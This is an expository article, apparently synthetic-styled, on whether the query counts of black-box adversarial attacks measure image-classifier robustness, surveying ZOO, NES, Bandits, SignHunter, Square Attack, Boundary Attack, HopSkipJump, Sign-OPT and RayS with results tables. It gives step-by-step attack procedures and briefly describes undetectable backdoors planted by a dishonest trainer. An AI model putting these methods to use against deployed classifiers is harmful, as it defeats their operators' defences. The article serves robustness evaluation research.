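# Query counts of black-box attacks as a measure of model robustness

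## What the query count of an attack is meant to measure

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label for it. Carefully chosen changes to a picture can make the classifier return the wrong label even when they are too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. A *black-box attack* is a procedure for finding adversarial examples without looking inside the classifier, using only the outputs it returns for the inputs the attacker sends. Sending one input and receiving its output is one *query*, and researchers usually report the effort of a black-box attack as the number of queries it makes before it succeeds.

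People who design attacks use the query count to show that a new attack needs fewer queries than earlier ones. People who evaluate models also use it, reasoning that a model that takes 5,000 queries to fool is more robust than one that takes 50. The count is fairly reliable for comparing attacks as long as the model and the rules stay fixed, but it is much less reliable for comparing models because it also depends on which attack the evaluator chose.

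### The picture, the budget and the goal

Take a photograph of a tabby cat, 224 pixels on a side, with three colour channels. For the classifier this is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier turns the list into one score per class (there are 1,000 classes in the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs), and its label is the class with the highest score. Suppose it labels the cat correctly. Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for the correct label and $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$. Following Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, a second image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

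$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d.$$

In words: the label is wrong, the change is no larger than ε, and the result is still a picture (here $d$ is 150,528).

The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, which has meaning only when the norm used to measure the change is specified. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ImageNet tests of Andriushchenko and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, so the attacker may change every number in the cat photograph by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their ℓ2 budget is 5, which allows an attacker to change all 150,528 numbers by about 0.013 each, or to change 25 of them from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Changing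 those 25 numbers would far exceed the ℓ∞ budget, while changing every number by the full 0.05 would give an ℓ2 norm of about 19, well over the ℓ2 budget. Because the two budgets allow different sets of pictures, a query count is close to useless without its norm and ε.

The query count also depends on the attacker's goal. An *untargeted* attack on the cat succeeds with any wrong label, even "lynx". A *targeted* attack needs a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "fire engine". Any picture that achieves the targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one, so the best possible untargeted attack never needs more queries than the best possible targeted attack.

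The word "succeeds" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) separates attacks that keep the change within a fixed ε and need only a wrong label from attacks that look for the smallest change that produces one. The search for the smallest change has no natural stopping point, so the query count has to be the number of queries needed to bring the change below a chosen size.

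### What the attacker gets back

A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which tells how fast the cat score rises or falls as each of the picture's 150,528 numbers changes. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker then changes the picture in the direction that lowers the cat score fastest.

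*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks by how much of the model's output the attacker receives. A *score-based* attacker receives the score for each class, such as 0.91 for tabby cat and 0.05 for lynx. A *decision-based* attacker receives only the label "tabby cat". Suppose the attacker adds a faint vertical stripe to the photograph and the cat score drops from 0.91 to 0.88. A score-based attacker learns that the stripe helped and keeps it, while a decision-based attacker gets "tabby cat" both times and learns almost nothing. In an untargeted attack, each label amounts to one yes-or-no answer, which is informative mainly near the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Five hundred queries with scores therefore provide much more information than five hundred with labels.

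Real systems do not always fit these levels. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, lists services that return scores for only the top few classes, and attackers who get no queries at all, such as a malware author who cannot test anything against the victim's detector before sending the file. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, measured by the number of queries. An attacker who makes more queries knows more of the function, and one with infinitely many queries knows it exactly.

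### Why anyone counts

Attackers have practical reasons to keep the number of queries low. Commercial services charge per request and limit the rate. Google's cloud vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019. At that rate, attacking a single image takes under six minutes with 10,000 queries and more than nine hours with a million. Most of these attacks also send a long run of nearly identical pictures from one customer, which an operator can look for and treat as fraud. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) based its formulation on these constraints, with every query carrying a cost or a risk of detection, and pointed out that earlier black-box work had not explicitly tried to keep the total down. Researchers also benefit from attacks that need fewer queries, because they are easier to run as tests.

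None of these reasons holds in every deployment. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights even from the machine's owner. The attacker still has only black-box access, but nobody meters the queries, so making ten times as many takes ten times as long and has little other effect on the attacker. Inferring the burden on the attacker from the number of queries therefore also requires knowing how the model is deployed.

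### A measured count is an upper bound

Suppose an attack changes the cat's label after 3,000 queries. That proves that 3,000 queries are enough. It doesn't prove that they are necessary, since another attack might do it in 40. If $N_A$ is the number of queries that attack $A$ makes and $N^*$ is the fewest that any attack could manage, then

$$N^* \le N_A \quad \text{for every attack } A,$$

and running more attacks can only bring the best known figure down. A low count therefore proves that the model is weak. A high count may mean a strong model, or it may mean a poor attack, and the number alone doesn't distinguish them.

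$N^*$ has to be defined carefully, because for one fixed classifier and one fixed photograph, an "attack" could be a program with the right adversarial example already written into it, which needs no search. Głuch and Urbanke avoid this by limiting what the attacker knows. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training data. They then ask for the smallest number of queries with which some such attacker can cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow, with 99% probability over the draw of the training data. This is a sensible version of $N^*$, and they prove lower bounds on it for two synthetic tasks. But it describes a training method rather than a single trained network, so running an attack on a trained network and counting the queries does not measure it.

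The gap between $N_A$ and $N^*$ can be very large. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran four black-box attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The *robust accuracy*, the share of images still labeled correctly, was as follows.

| Attack | Robust accuracy after at most 10,000 queries |
|---|---|
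| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

An evaluator who had only SignHunter would have recorded nearly every image as needing more than 10,000 queries. These high counts come from SignHunter itself, which tries only changes that move every pixel by the same amount. Such changes are a small part of what an ℓ2 budget allows, and they happen to work poorly. Square Attack, a random search over square patches, does not have this restriction.

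Query counts also fall over time because attacks improve, even when classifiers are no weaker. According to *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark suite, the first decision-based attack took on the order of a million queries for one image, and by 2021 two newer ones took fewer than a thousand on ImageNet.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while an experiment can only show that the attacks tried did not. They recommend that evaluators assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary and adapt their attacks to the particular defence, since stock attacks with default settings were tuned on other models and may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

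Cryptographers face the same gap with the *work factor* of a cipher, the effort it takes to break it. The US standards institute, NIST, expresses this effort as *security strength* in bits, where $S$ bits means roughly $2^S$ operations. In practice, the figure is based on the best known attack, which for AES-128 takes about $2^{126}$ operations, compared with $2^{128}$ for trying every key. People trust that figure because cryptanalysts have tried for more than two decades without improving on it by much, whereas the query count of a classifier often comes from a few standard attacks.

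### Whether an example exists, and how hard it is to find

Even for a perfect attack, the query count would depend on both whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget ε and how much searching it takes to find one. If the model mislabels no image within ε of the original image, every attack will use up its queries without success. An attack may also use up its queries when such images exist but are rare or hard to reach, and the log will look the same in both cases.

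Dong and colleagues give a small example of the difference. The same attack reduces two defences to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. They count the second as more "resistant" to that attack, while granting that the worst-case accuracy of both models is zero. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the extra resistance doesn't protect the model from an attacker willing to take 100 steps.

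*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's *obscurity* to an attack as its average loss under the worst change that the budget allows, minus the average loss that the attack causes. Obscurity is large when adversarial examples are plentiful but the attack misses them. When Uesato and colleagues re-attacked published defences with a stronger method, the accuracy of one ImageNet defence fell from 75% to 0%, and that of PixelDefend, a defence tested on the small images of CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to under 10%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, hardly moved from its 47%. Most of the apparent robustness of the defences that failed had been obscurity. A common cause of obscurity is *gradient masking*, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker but, as Carlini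 and colleagues stress, the set of adversarial examples does not shrink.

Adversarial examples can be hard to find because of the model itself, not only because the attack is weak. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) observes that theorists had mostly asked whether adversarial examples "merely exist", and defines an attacker's query complexity in order to also study models whose adversarial examples exist but are hard to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) prove that such models are possible by constructing one with digital signatures, short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In the simplest form of the construction, every input carries a signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. To fool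 it, an attacker has to alter the input and then forge a matching signature. The forgery is short enough to fit within the perturbation budget, so adversarial examples exist, and an attacker with unlimited time could find them by trying every signature. An attacker with realistic computing power can't find them without breaking the signature scheme, so a high query count would reflect a real property of the model. Garg and colleagues left open whether anything similar is possible for practical problems such as image classification.

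*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can build a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example that the holder of a secret key can compute directly. No efficient tester without the key can distinguish this classifier from its honest version, so if the honest version would have been perfectly robust, the tester's query attacks will fail on both. The trainer, who has the key, can fool the backdoored one with a single query. The number of queries needed to attack the same model on the same image therefore depends on what the attacker knows beforehand.

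### Model or attack

A query count may be a property of the model or of the particular attack used. If it is a property of the model, it can serve as a stable measure of how many queries an attacker needs. Otherwise, it is a benchmark score for attack software and will go out of date with the software.

The query count is at least partly a property of the model. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, reports that images far from the decision boundary take more queries across a range of attacks, and that newer architectures such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resist attacks better than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The ImageNet results of Andriushchenko and colleagues also support this. They give average query counts for five score-based attacks on three undefended networks under the same ℓ∞ budget. On average, all five attacks needed the most queries against Inception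 v3, fewer against ResNet-50 and the fewest against VGG-16.

On ResNet-50, the choice of attack changes the size of the count about tenfold, with those five averages ranging from 73 queries to 727. The agreement about the order of three ordinary networks also may not hold for models with defences. Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences can reverse under a single attack when the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps changes. A reliable order might be enough for choosing between two models, but estimating how many queries an attack would need requires the count itself.

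## How score-based attacks use their queries

A score-based attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly, submitting it and seeing how far the scores move. ZOO, an attack from 2017, does this for one pixel value at a time, which takes an enormous number of queries. Later attacks used fewer queries by making fewer of these measurements. Square Attack, which researchers still use as a benchmark in 2026, doesn't estimate the gradient at all.

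Each of these attacks needs a single number that tells the attacker whether a change helped. A common choice is the *margin loss*, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class:

$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

If the classifier gives the cat photograph 0.91 for tabby cat and 0.05 for lynx, the margin is 0.86. The margin falls as the attack progresses and turns negative when the label becomes wrong. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual attack as a loop that keeps generating new pictures until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out. Generating one new picture can take several queries, so an attack may use many more queries than iterations.

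### One value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate each component of the gradient by raising one number in the picture by a tiny amount $h$, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the two losses:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a picture that is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is 0.0001. Each value takes two queries. The cat photograph has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, or nearly three hours at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service allowed. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. Comparing each raised value with the unchanged picture would reduce the number of queries per gradient to 150,529, which is still far too many.

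ZOO therefore estimates the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, updates them and picks another 128, so each update takes about 256 queries. On large pictures, it also searches for a 32 by 32 pixel change and enlarges it to full size, which leaves 3,072 values to work on. When progress stalls, it moves to a 64 by 64 grid and concentrates on the regions where it has already made large changes. Even so, *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that an attack on an ImageNet classifier took hundreds of thousands of queries.

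### Random directions, memory and tiles

A cheaper method is to change the whole picture at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws $n$ patterns of random noise $u_1,\dots,u_n$, each as large as the picture, and sends the picture with each pattern added and then subtracted:

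$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

$F$ is the score or loss that the attacker tracks, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The sum weights each pattern by how much it changes $F$. With 50 patterns, the estimate takes 100 queries, regardless of the size of the image.

Fifty random directions capture very little of a gradient with 150,528 components, but an attack that takes many steps can succeed with such poor estimates. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate an estimate has to be. They took a single step of size 0.05 on ImageNet images, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's components and random signs for the rest. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing, and the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

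NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images in the harder targeted setting, with a median of 11,550 queries and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of ε = 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues say this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods based on gradient estimation needed.

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least-squares estimation, which is optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But attackers do know that the gradient changes slowly from one step to the next. Successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Attackers also know that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values.

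Ilyas and colleagues built an attack called Bandits on these two facts. It keeps a running estimate of the gradient instead of starting over at every step. Each round makes two queries, one with the estimate shifted slightly along a random direction and one with it shifted the opposite way. The attack moves the estimate towards whichever version raised the classifier's loss more, then updates the picture. The estimate has only one value per square tile, so tiles $k$ pixels wide reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of $k^2$.

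On Inception v3, with 10,000 queries allowed per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images in the ℓ∞ test. Reusing the previous estimate reduced the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it further to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the mean number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with reuse alone and to 703 with both changes.

### Signs only

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the strongest single step moves every input value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The size of the gradient at each value doesn't affect that step, so queries that measure it are mostly wasted. SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), searches for the signs directly.

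SignHunter starts by guessing the sign of the change to each input value, for example that every value should go up. It flips all the signs, makes a query and undoes the flip if the result is worse for the attacker. It then does the same with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, each eighth and so on. An early flip tests tens of thousands of values with one query, and whether SignHunter keeps it depends on their combined effect, to which the values with the steepest gradients contribute most.

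Continuing the search down to single values would take up to 524,287 flips for the cat photograph, more than the number of queries ZOO needs to estimate the full gradient. Even if each query revealed exactly how many signs were right, an attacker would need at least $n/\log_2(n+1)$ queries to identify all $n$ signs, or about 8,750 for this photograph. SignHunter usually succeeds on ImageNet networks in under a hundred queries, so it stops long before identifying most of the signs.

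Another advantage of SignHunter is that it makes its test changes at the full ε, so every query is also an attempt at an adversarial example. ZOO's test changes are so small that they almost never alter the label, so they serve only as measurements. Against an undefended classifier of handwritten digits, SignHunter fooled the model on every image with an average of 12 queries.

### Square Attack, step by step

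Square Attack uses random search instead of a gradient. At each step it makes a random change to the input, queries the model with the result, and keeps the change if the margin loss falls. Andriushchenko and colleagues put most of their design effort into choosing which random changes to try.

1. It covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each of the three colour channels, a coin flip decides whether to add ε or subtract it. The attack sends this striped picture as its first query and records the margin.
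2. It sets the side of a square from a parameter $p$, the share of the picture to change. For a picture $w$ pixels wide, the side is the whole number nearest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$. With $p$ = 0.05 and $w$ = 224 this is $\sqrt{2508.8} \approx 50.1$, so the first square is 50 pixels wide and covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels.
3. It puts the square at a random position and picks a random sign for each colour channel. It then adds 2ε or −2ε to every value of that channel inside the square.
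4. It clips the result so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1. A value that was at −ε ends up at +ε after adding 2ε, and a value already at +ε stays there. The step therefore wipes out whatever pattern the square contained and replaces it with one uniform tint.
5. It makes one query. If the margin is lower than the best so far, the new picture becomes the current one, and otherwise the attack discards it. If the label is wrong, the attack stops.

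Steps 2 to 5 repeat with smaller and smaller squares, so the early squares make coarse changes and the later ones refine them. For a budget of 10,000 queries, $p$ halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The side of the square drops to 35 pixels at the first halving, 25 at the second and 18 at the third, and ends at 3.

The schedule scales with the query budget. With a budget of only 1,000 queries, the attack uses 3-pixel squares from iteration 800, when the longer attack would still be using 18-pixel ones. The budget therefore affects how the attack searches as well as when it stops, so the success rate after 1,000 queries may differ between the two runs.

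The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters to the image. A 50-by-50-pixel square contains 2,304 complete 3-by-3 windows, while the same number of pixels scattered at random would contain almost none. In practice, scattered changes need several times more queries. Since the attack uses no gradients, gradient masking doesn't hinder it the way it hinders attacks that estimate them.

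### What the margin loss contributes

The choice of loss can change how robust a model appears. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with ε = 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and on 85.0% with cross-entropy, which here depends only on the probability of the correct class.

Tariolle and Yger argue that the cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of "tabby cat" without raising that of any particular rival, so the freed probability spreads over hundreds of other classes. The attack moves towards "lynx" for a while and then towards another class, and the queries spent on abandoned classes are wasted. The margin loss, by contrast, always includes the current strongest rival. In support of this explanation, the cross-entropy attack's success rate rose to 98.0% when Tariolle and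 Yger made it commit early to the leading wrong class.

With cross-entropy loss and 10,000 queries, Square Attack fooled ViT-B/16 on all 100 test images and ResNet-50 on only 81%. Most of this difference comes from cross-entropy working badly on ResNet-50, and switching to the margin loss nearly removes it. The cross-entropy results alone would make ResNet-50 seem more robust than ViT-B/16, the opposite of the order that *BlackboxBench* reports.

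### Bandits, SignHunter and Square Attack compared

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The means and medians cover only successful attacks on images that the network had labelled correctly.

| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
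| | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

Square Attack has the lowest figure in every comparison, even though its means include some hard images that the other attacks' means leave out because those attacks failed on them. Its ℓ2 version needs many more queries and has a less clear lead. The gaps between means and medians show that most images need few queries, while a small number need hundreds or thousands.

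The order of the networks can depend on whether the mean or the median is used. With SignHunter, VGG-16 was easier to attack than ResNet-50 by mean query count (95 against 129) but slightly harder by median (43 against 39).

Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that, for at least half of the images it attacked successfully, the striped picture alone was enough. The attack had not yet placed a square or used any score to decide what to try, so an attacker who saw only labels could have sent the same random stripes with the same result. For those images, the count reflects the network's weakness to fine stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues observed in convolutional networks generally, rather than how well the search works. When ε was cut from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016), the stripes alone were no longer enough for most images, and the median rose to 115.

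For targeted attacks, the margin loss worked less well because the highest-scoring class other than the target kept changing, so Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to cross-entropy on the target class. With this loss, the attack always succeeded on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 with up to 100,000 queries. Its median was 2,859 queries, about a quarter of the NES median on the same network.

The random choices inside Square Attack have little effect on its average query count. Over ten runs on ResNet-50 with different random seeds, the mean was 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, reran the attack on the same three networks under the same budgets and got means of 217, 78 and 31, close to the original 197, 73 and 31.

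Bandits was much less consistent. Its mean query count on Inception v3 was 1,117 in the original paper and 957 after Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in the code, which selected the images to attack without first standardising the pixel values as the network expects. Wang got 1,339. On VGG-16, the corrected code gave a mean of 394, while Wang got 596, about 50% more. A published query count can therefore depend partly on the software set-up rather than on the model or the attack method.

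### Where score-based attacks stand in 2026

Square Attack is still the standard baseline for new work. *Superpixel Attack* (2025), which divides the image by content instead of into squares, notes that Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a new defence, calls Square Attack "very powerful" and says that strong score-based attacks can succeed with only dozens of queries.

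Some recent methods improve on measures other than the query count. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) tested a general-purpose optimiser against Square Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. Square Attack succeeded on every image. The optimiser found smaller and less visible changes but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) describes an attack that keeps 50 candidate changes at once and moves them all towards a weighted average in which the best candidates count most. Searching over low-resolution changes on 10,000 ImageNet images, it averaged 417 queries on Inception v3 compared with 1,388 for NES, 250 on ResNet-50 compared with 1,044, and 140 on VGG-16 compared with 729. Its means are two to five times those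 Square Attack reached in 2020 on the same architectures. On targeted ImageNet attacks, it did worse than NES.

More queries may also help little against a model trained to resist attack. Tariolle and Yger ran Square Attack on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and it succeeded on between 56% and 70% of images. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed after using the entire budget for all but 9 or 10 of the 50 images. The average query count over successful attacks would make this network look easy to fool, even though the attack failed on many images.

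The lowest query counts now come from attacks that use a surrogate model, a network that the attacker holds locally and can study without querying the target. *BlackboxBench* ran 29 query-based attacks under one protocol and ranked MCG, which uses a surrogate, as the best score-based attack. The query count for such an attack leaves out the work of obtaining and studying the surrogate, and it depends partly on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

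## How decision-based attacks use their queries

An attacker who sees only labels and changes the cat photograph slightly will nearly always get "tabby cat" back, as with the faint stripe. Cheng, Le and colleagues point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) that a loss computed from labels is a step function, flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. ZOO's tiny test changes and Square Attack's random squares would therefore not show this attacker which changes help until the label changes.

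Most decision-based attacks get around this by starting from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, usually one that looks nothing like the cat. They then use their queries to make it more like the cat photograph while keeping the label wrong.

### Boundary Attack's random walk

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first effective decision-based attack on ImageNet networks. For an untargeted attack on a photograph of a tabby cat, it generates random-noise images until the classifier labels one as something other than "tabby cat". For a targeted attack, it starts from a photograph of the target class, such as a fire engine.

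The attack then takes a random walk along the decision boundary. It moves the current picture a short way in a random direction that keeps its distance from the cat photograph the same, and makes a query. If the label is still wrong, it moves the picture slightly towards the cat photograph and makes another query. It keeps the new picture if that label is wrong too, and otherwise returns to the old one.

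The attack also uses the model's answers to set the length of its steps. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over short distances, so about half of the random sideways moves from a point on it should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for this to hold, and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the steps towards the photograph in a similar way and has converged when they shrink to zero.

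Against ResNet-50, Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. But Boundary Attack produces convincing images long before it converges. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved it towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a human viewer would clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled the image a dalmatian.

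Boundary Attack is slow partly because it doesn't use the information that failed steps provide about where the boundary lies. When a step fails, the attack discards it and draws another direction at random.

### HopSkipJump, step by step

Each round of HopSkipJump starts with the original image and an image the model misclassifies. The attack uses both failed and successful steps to estimate the orientation of the model's decision boundary.

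The attack first finds the boundary between the two pictures by binary search. It blends them in equal parts and queries the classifier. If the label is wrong, the boundary lies between the blend and the cat photograph, and if the label is "tabby cat", it lies between the blend and the other picture. Each query halves the segment of the line between the pictures in which the boundary must lie. For the ℓ2 version, Chen and colleagues stop when this segment is $d^{-3/2}$ of the line's original length, which for the cat photograph is about one part in 58 million and takes 26 queries. They keep the wrongly labelled end of the segment. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) note in *PopSkipJump* that a single incorrect answer can misdirect this search, so HopSkipJump relies on the classifier giving consistent labels.

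From this boundary point $x_t$, the attack estimates the direction that leads most directly into the wrongly labelled region. It draws $B$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_B$, each of length 1, makes one query a tiny distance δ along each, and computes

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\phi(x_t+\delta u_1)\,u_1+\dots+\phi(x_t+\delta u_B)\,u_B}{B}.$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is "tabby cat". Each direction is multiplied by its $\phi$, and the average of the results points across the boundary. NES uses almost the same sum, but multiplies each direction by a difference in score instead of by 1 or −1. Chen and colleagues prove that, as δ shrinks, the expected value of the estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient at the boundary. Because $x_t$ is always slightly on the wrong-label side, more than half of the $\phi$ values tend to be 1. Chen and colleagues therefore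 subtract the average $\phi$ from each one, which makes the estimate less noisy.

The estimate is still very noisy for large pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive an approximation for its expected cosine similarity with the true gradient. At a flat boundary and with consistent labels, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d-1}{(2/\pi)\,n}}}$$

for $n$ queries. With 100 queries on the cat photograph, the expected similarity is about 0.02, where 0 would mean an unrelated direction. Reaching 0.5 would take about 79,000 queries. HopSkipJump doesn't wait for a good estimate and instead takes many steps in directions that are only slightly better than random.

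The attack next moves the picture along the estimated direction. In round $t$ it first tries a step equal to the current distance to the cat photograph divided by $\sqrt{t}$, and halves the step until the label is wrong. This takes the picture deeper into the wrongly labelled region and often further from the cat photograph. The next round's binary search moves the picture straight back towards the cat photograph until it meets the boundary again. If the direction was good, the new boundary point is closer to the cat photograph than the last one.

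Nearly all of the queries go into estimating directions. By default, HopSkipJump uses $100\sqrt{t}$ of them in round $t$, so 30 rounds take

$$100\sum_{t=1}^{30}\sqrt{t} \approx 11{,}200$$

queries. Thirty binary searches add 780 for a picture of this size, and testing the step lengths adds some more, for a total of about 12,000. The last ten rounds account for 45% of the direction queries, although by then the picture is usually close to the original and has less distance left to lose.

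### Searching along rays

Opt, the attack that Cheng, Le and colleagues proposed in 2018, searches over directions instead of pictures. Imagine a straight ray leaving the cat photograph in some direction θ. Close to the photograph the label is "tabby cat", and further out it may change. The attack looks for the direction in which it changes soonest, by minimising

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda>0 : \text{the label of } x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ is wrong}\right\}.$$

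A small change in direction usually changes this distance, $g$, only slightly. The attacker has therefore replaced a step function with a smooth one, and can estimate the gradient of $g$ the way a score-based attacker estimates the gradient of the loss.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) divides decision-based attacks into two operations. A *point test* takes one query to check whether the model mislabels the picture at a given distance in a given direction. A *distance measurement* takes several queries to find how far away the boundary is in that direction, usually by binary search. Locating it to within a thousandth of the search interval takes about ten queries.

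Opt relies almost entirely on distance measurements. To estimate the gradient of $g$, it measures the distance along the current direction and along 20 others made by small random changes to it, then weights each change by how much it lengthened or shortened the distance. Each measurement starts from the last known distance, moves outwards or inwards in 1% steps until the label changes, then narrows down the position by binary search. Opt takes further measurements to choose how far to turn towards the better direction.

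*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh et al., 2019) replaced most measurements of the distance to the boundary with single-query tests. If the boundary lies at distance 5 in the current direction, Sign-OPT tests the picture at distance 5 in a slightly different direction. A wrong label means that the boundary is closer in the new direction, and the correct label means that it is farther away. The attack doesn't learn how much closer or farther, but it can test 200 directions with 200 queries.

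The approximation from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues helps explain why this is a good exchange. If every direction gave an exact distance instead of a sign, the factor 2/π in the formula would become 1, so 100 exact measurements give the same accuracy as about 157 signs. At ten queries per measurement, the measurements take 1,000 queries, while point tests take 157. This rough sixfold reduction agrees with experiments in which Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

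Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both average a large number of plus and minus ones. Sign-OPT gets them by tilting a ray that starts at the original photograph, and HopSkipJump gets them by testing points around its current place on the boundary. In a comparison on small images, Cheng and colleagues found that HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended with a smaller change to the image.

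RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020), designed for the ℓ∞ norm, searches over directions instead of estimating a gradient. Each direction is a list of plus and minus signs, which RayS flips in smaller and smaller blocks, much as SignHunter does. It starts with all plus signs and a best distance of infinity, so it doesn't need a wrongly labelled picture to begin with. After each flip, it makes one point test at the best distance so far. If the label is "tabby cat", the new direction can't be shown to improve on the old one, and RayS drops it after one query. It runs a binary search for the new, shorter distance only when the label is wrong.

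Debenedetti and colleagues counted where the queries went in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Attack | How it finds a better direction | Queries in point tests | Queries in distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (ℓ2) | Tries one random step at a time | 100% | 0% |
| Opt (ℓ2) | Measures the distance in several random directions | 2% | 98% |
| Sign-OPT (ℓ2) | Makes one test in each of many random directions | 77% | 23% |
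| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | Makes one test in each of many random directions | 93% | 7% |
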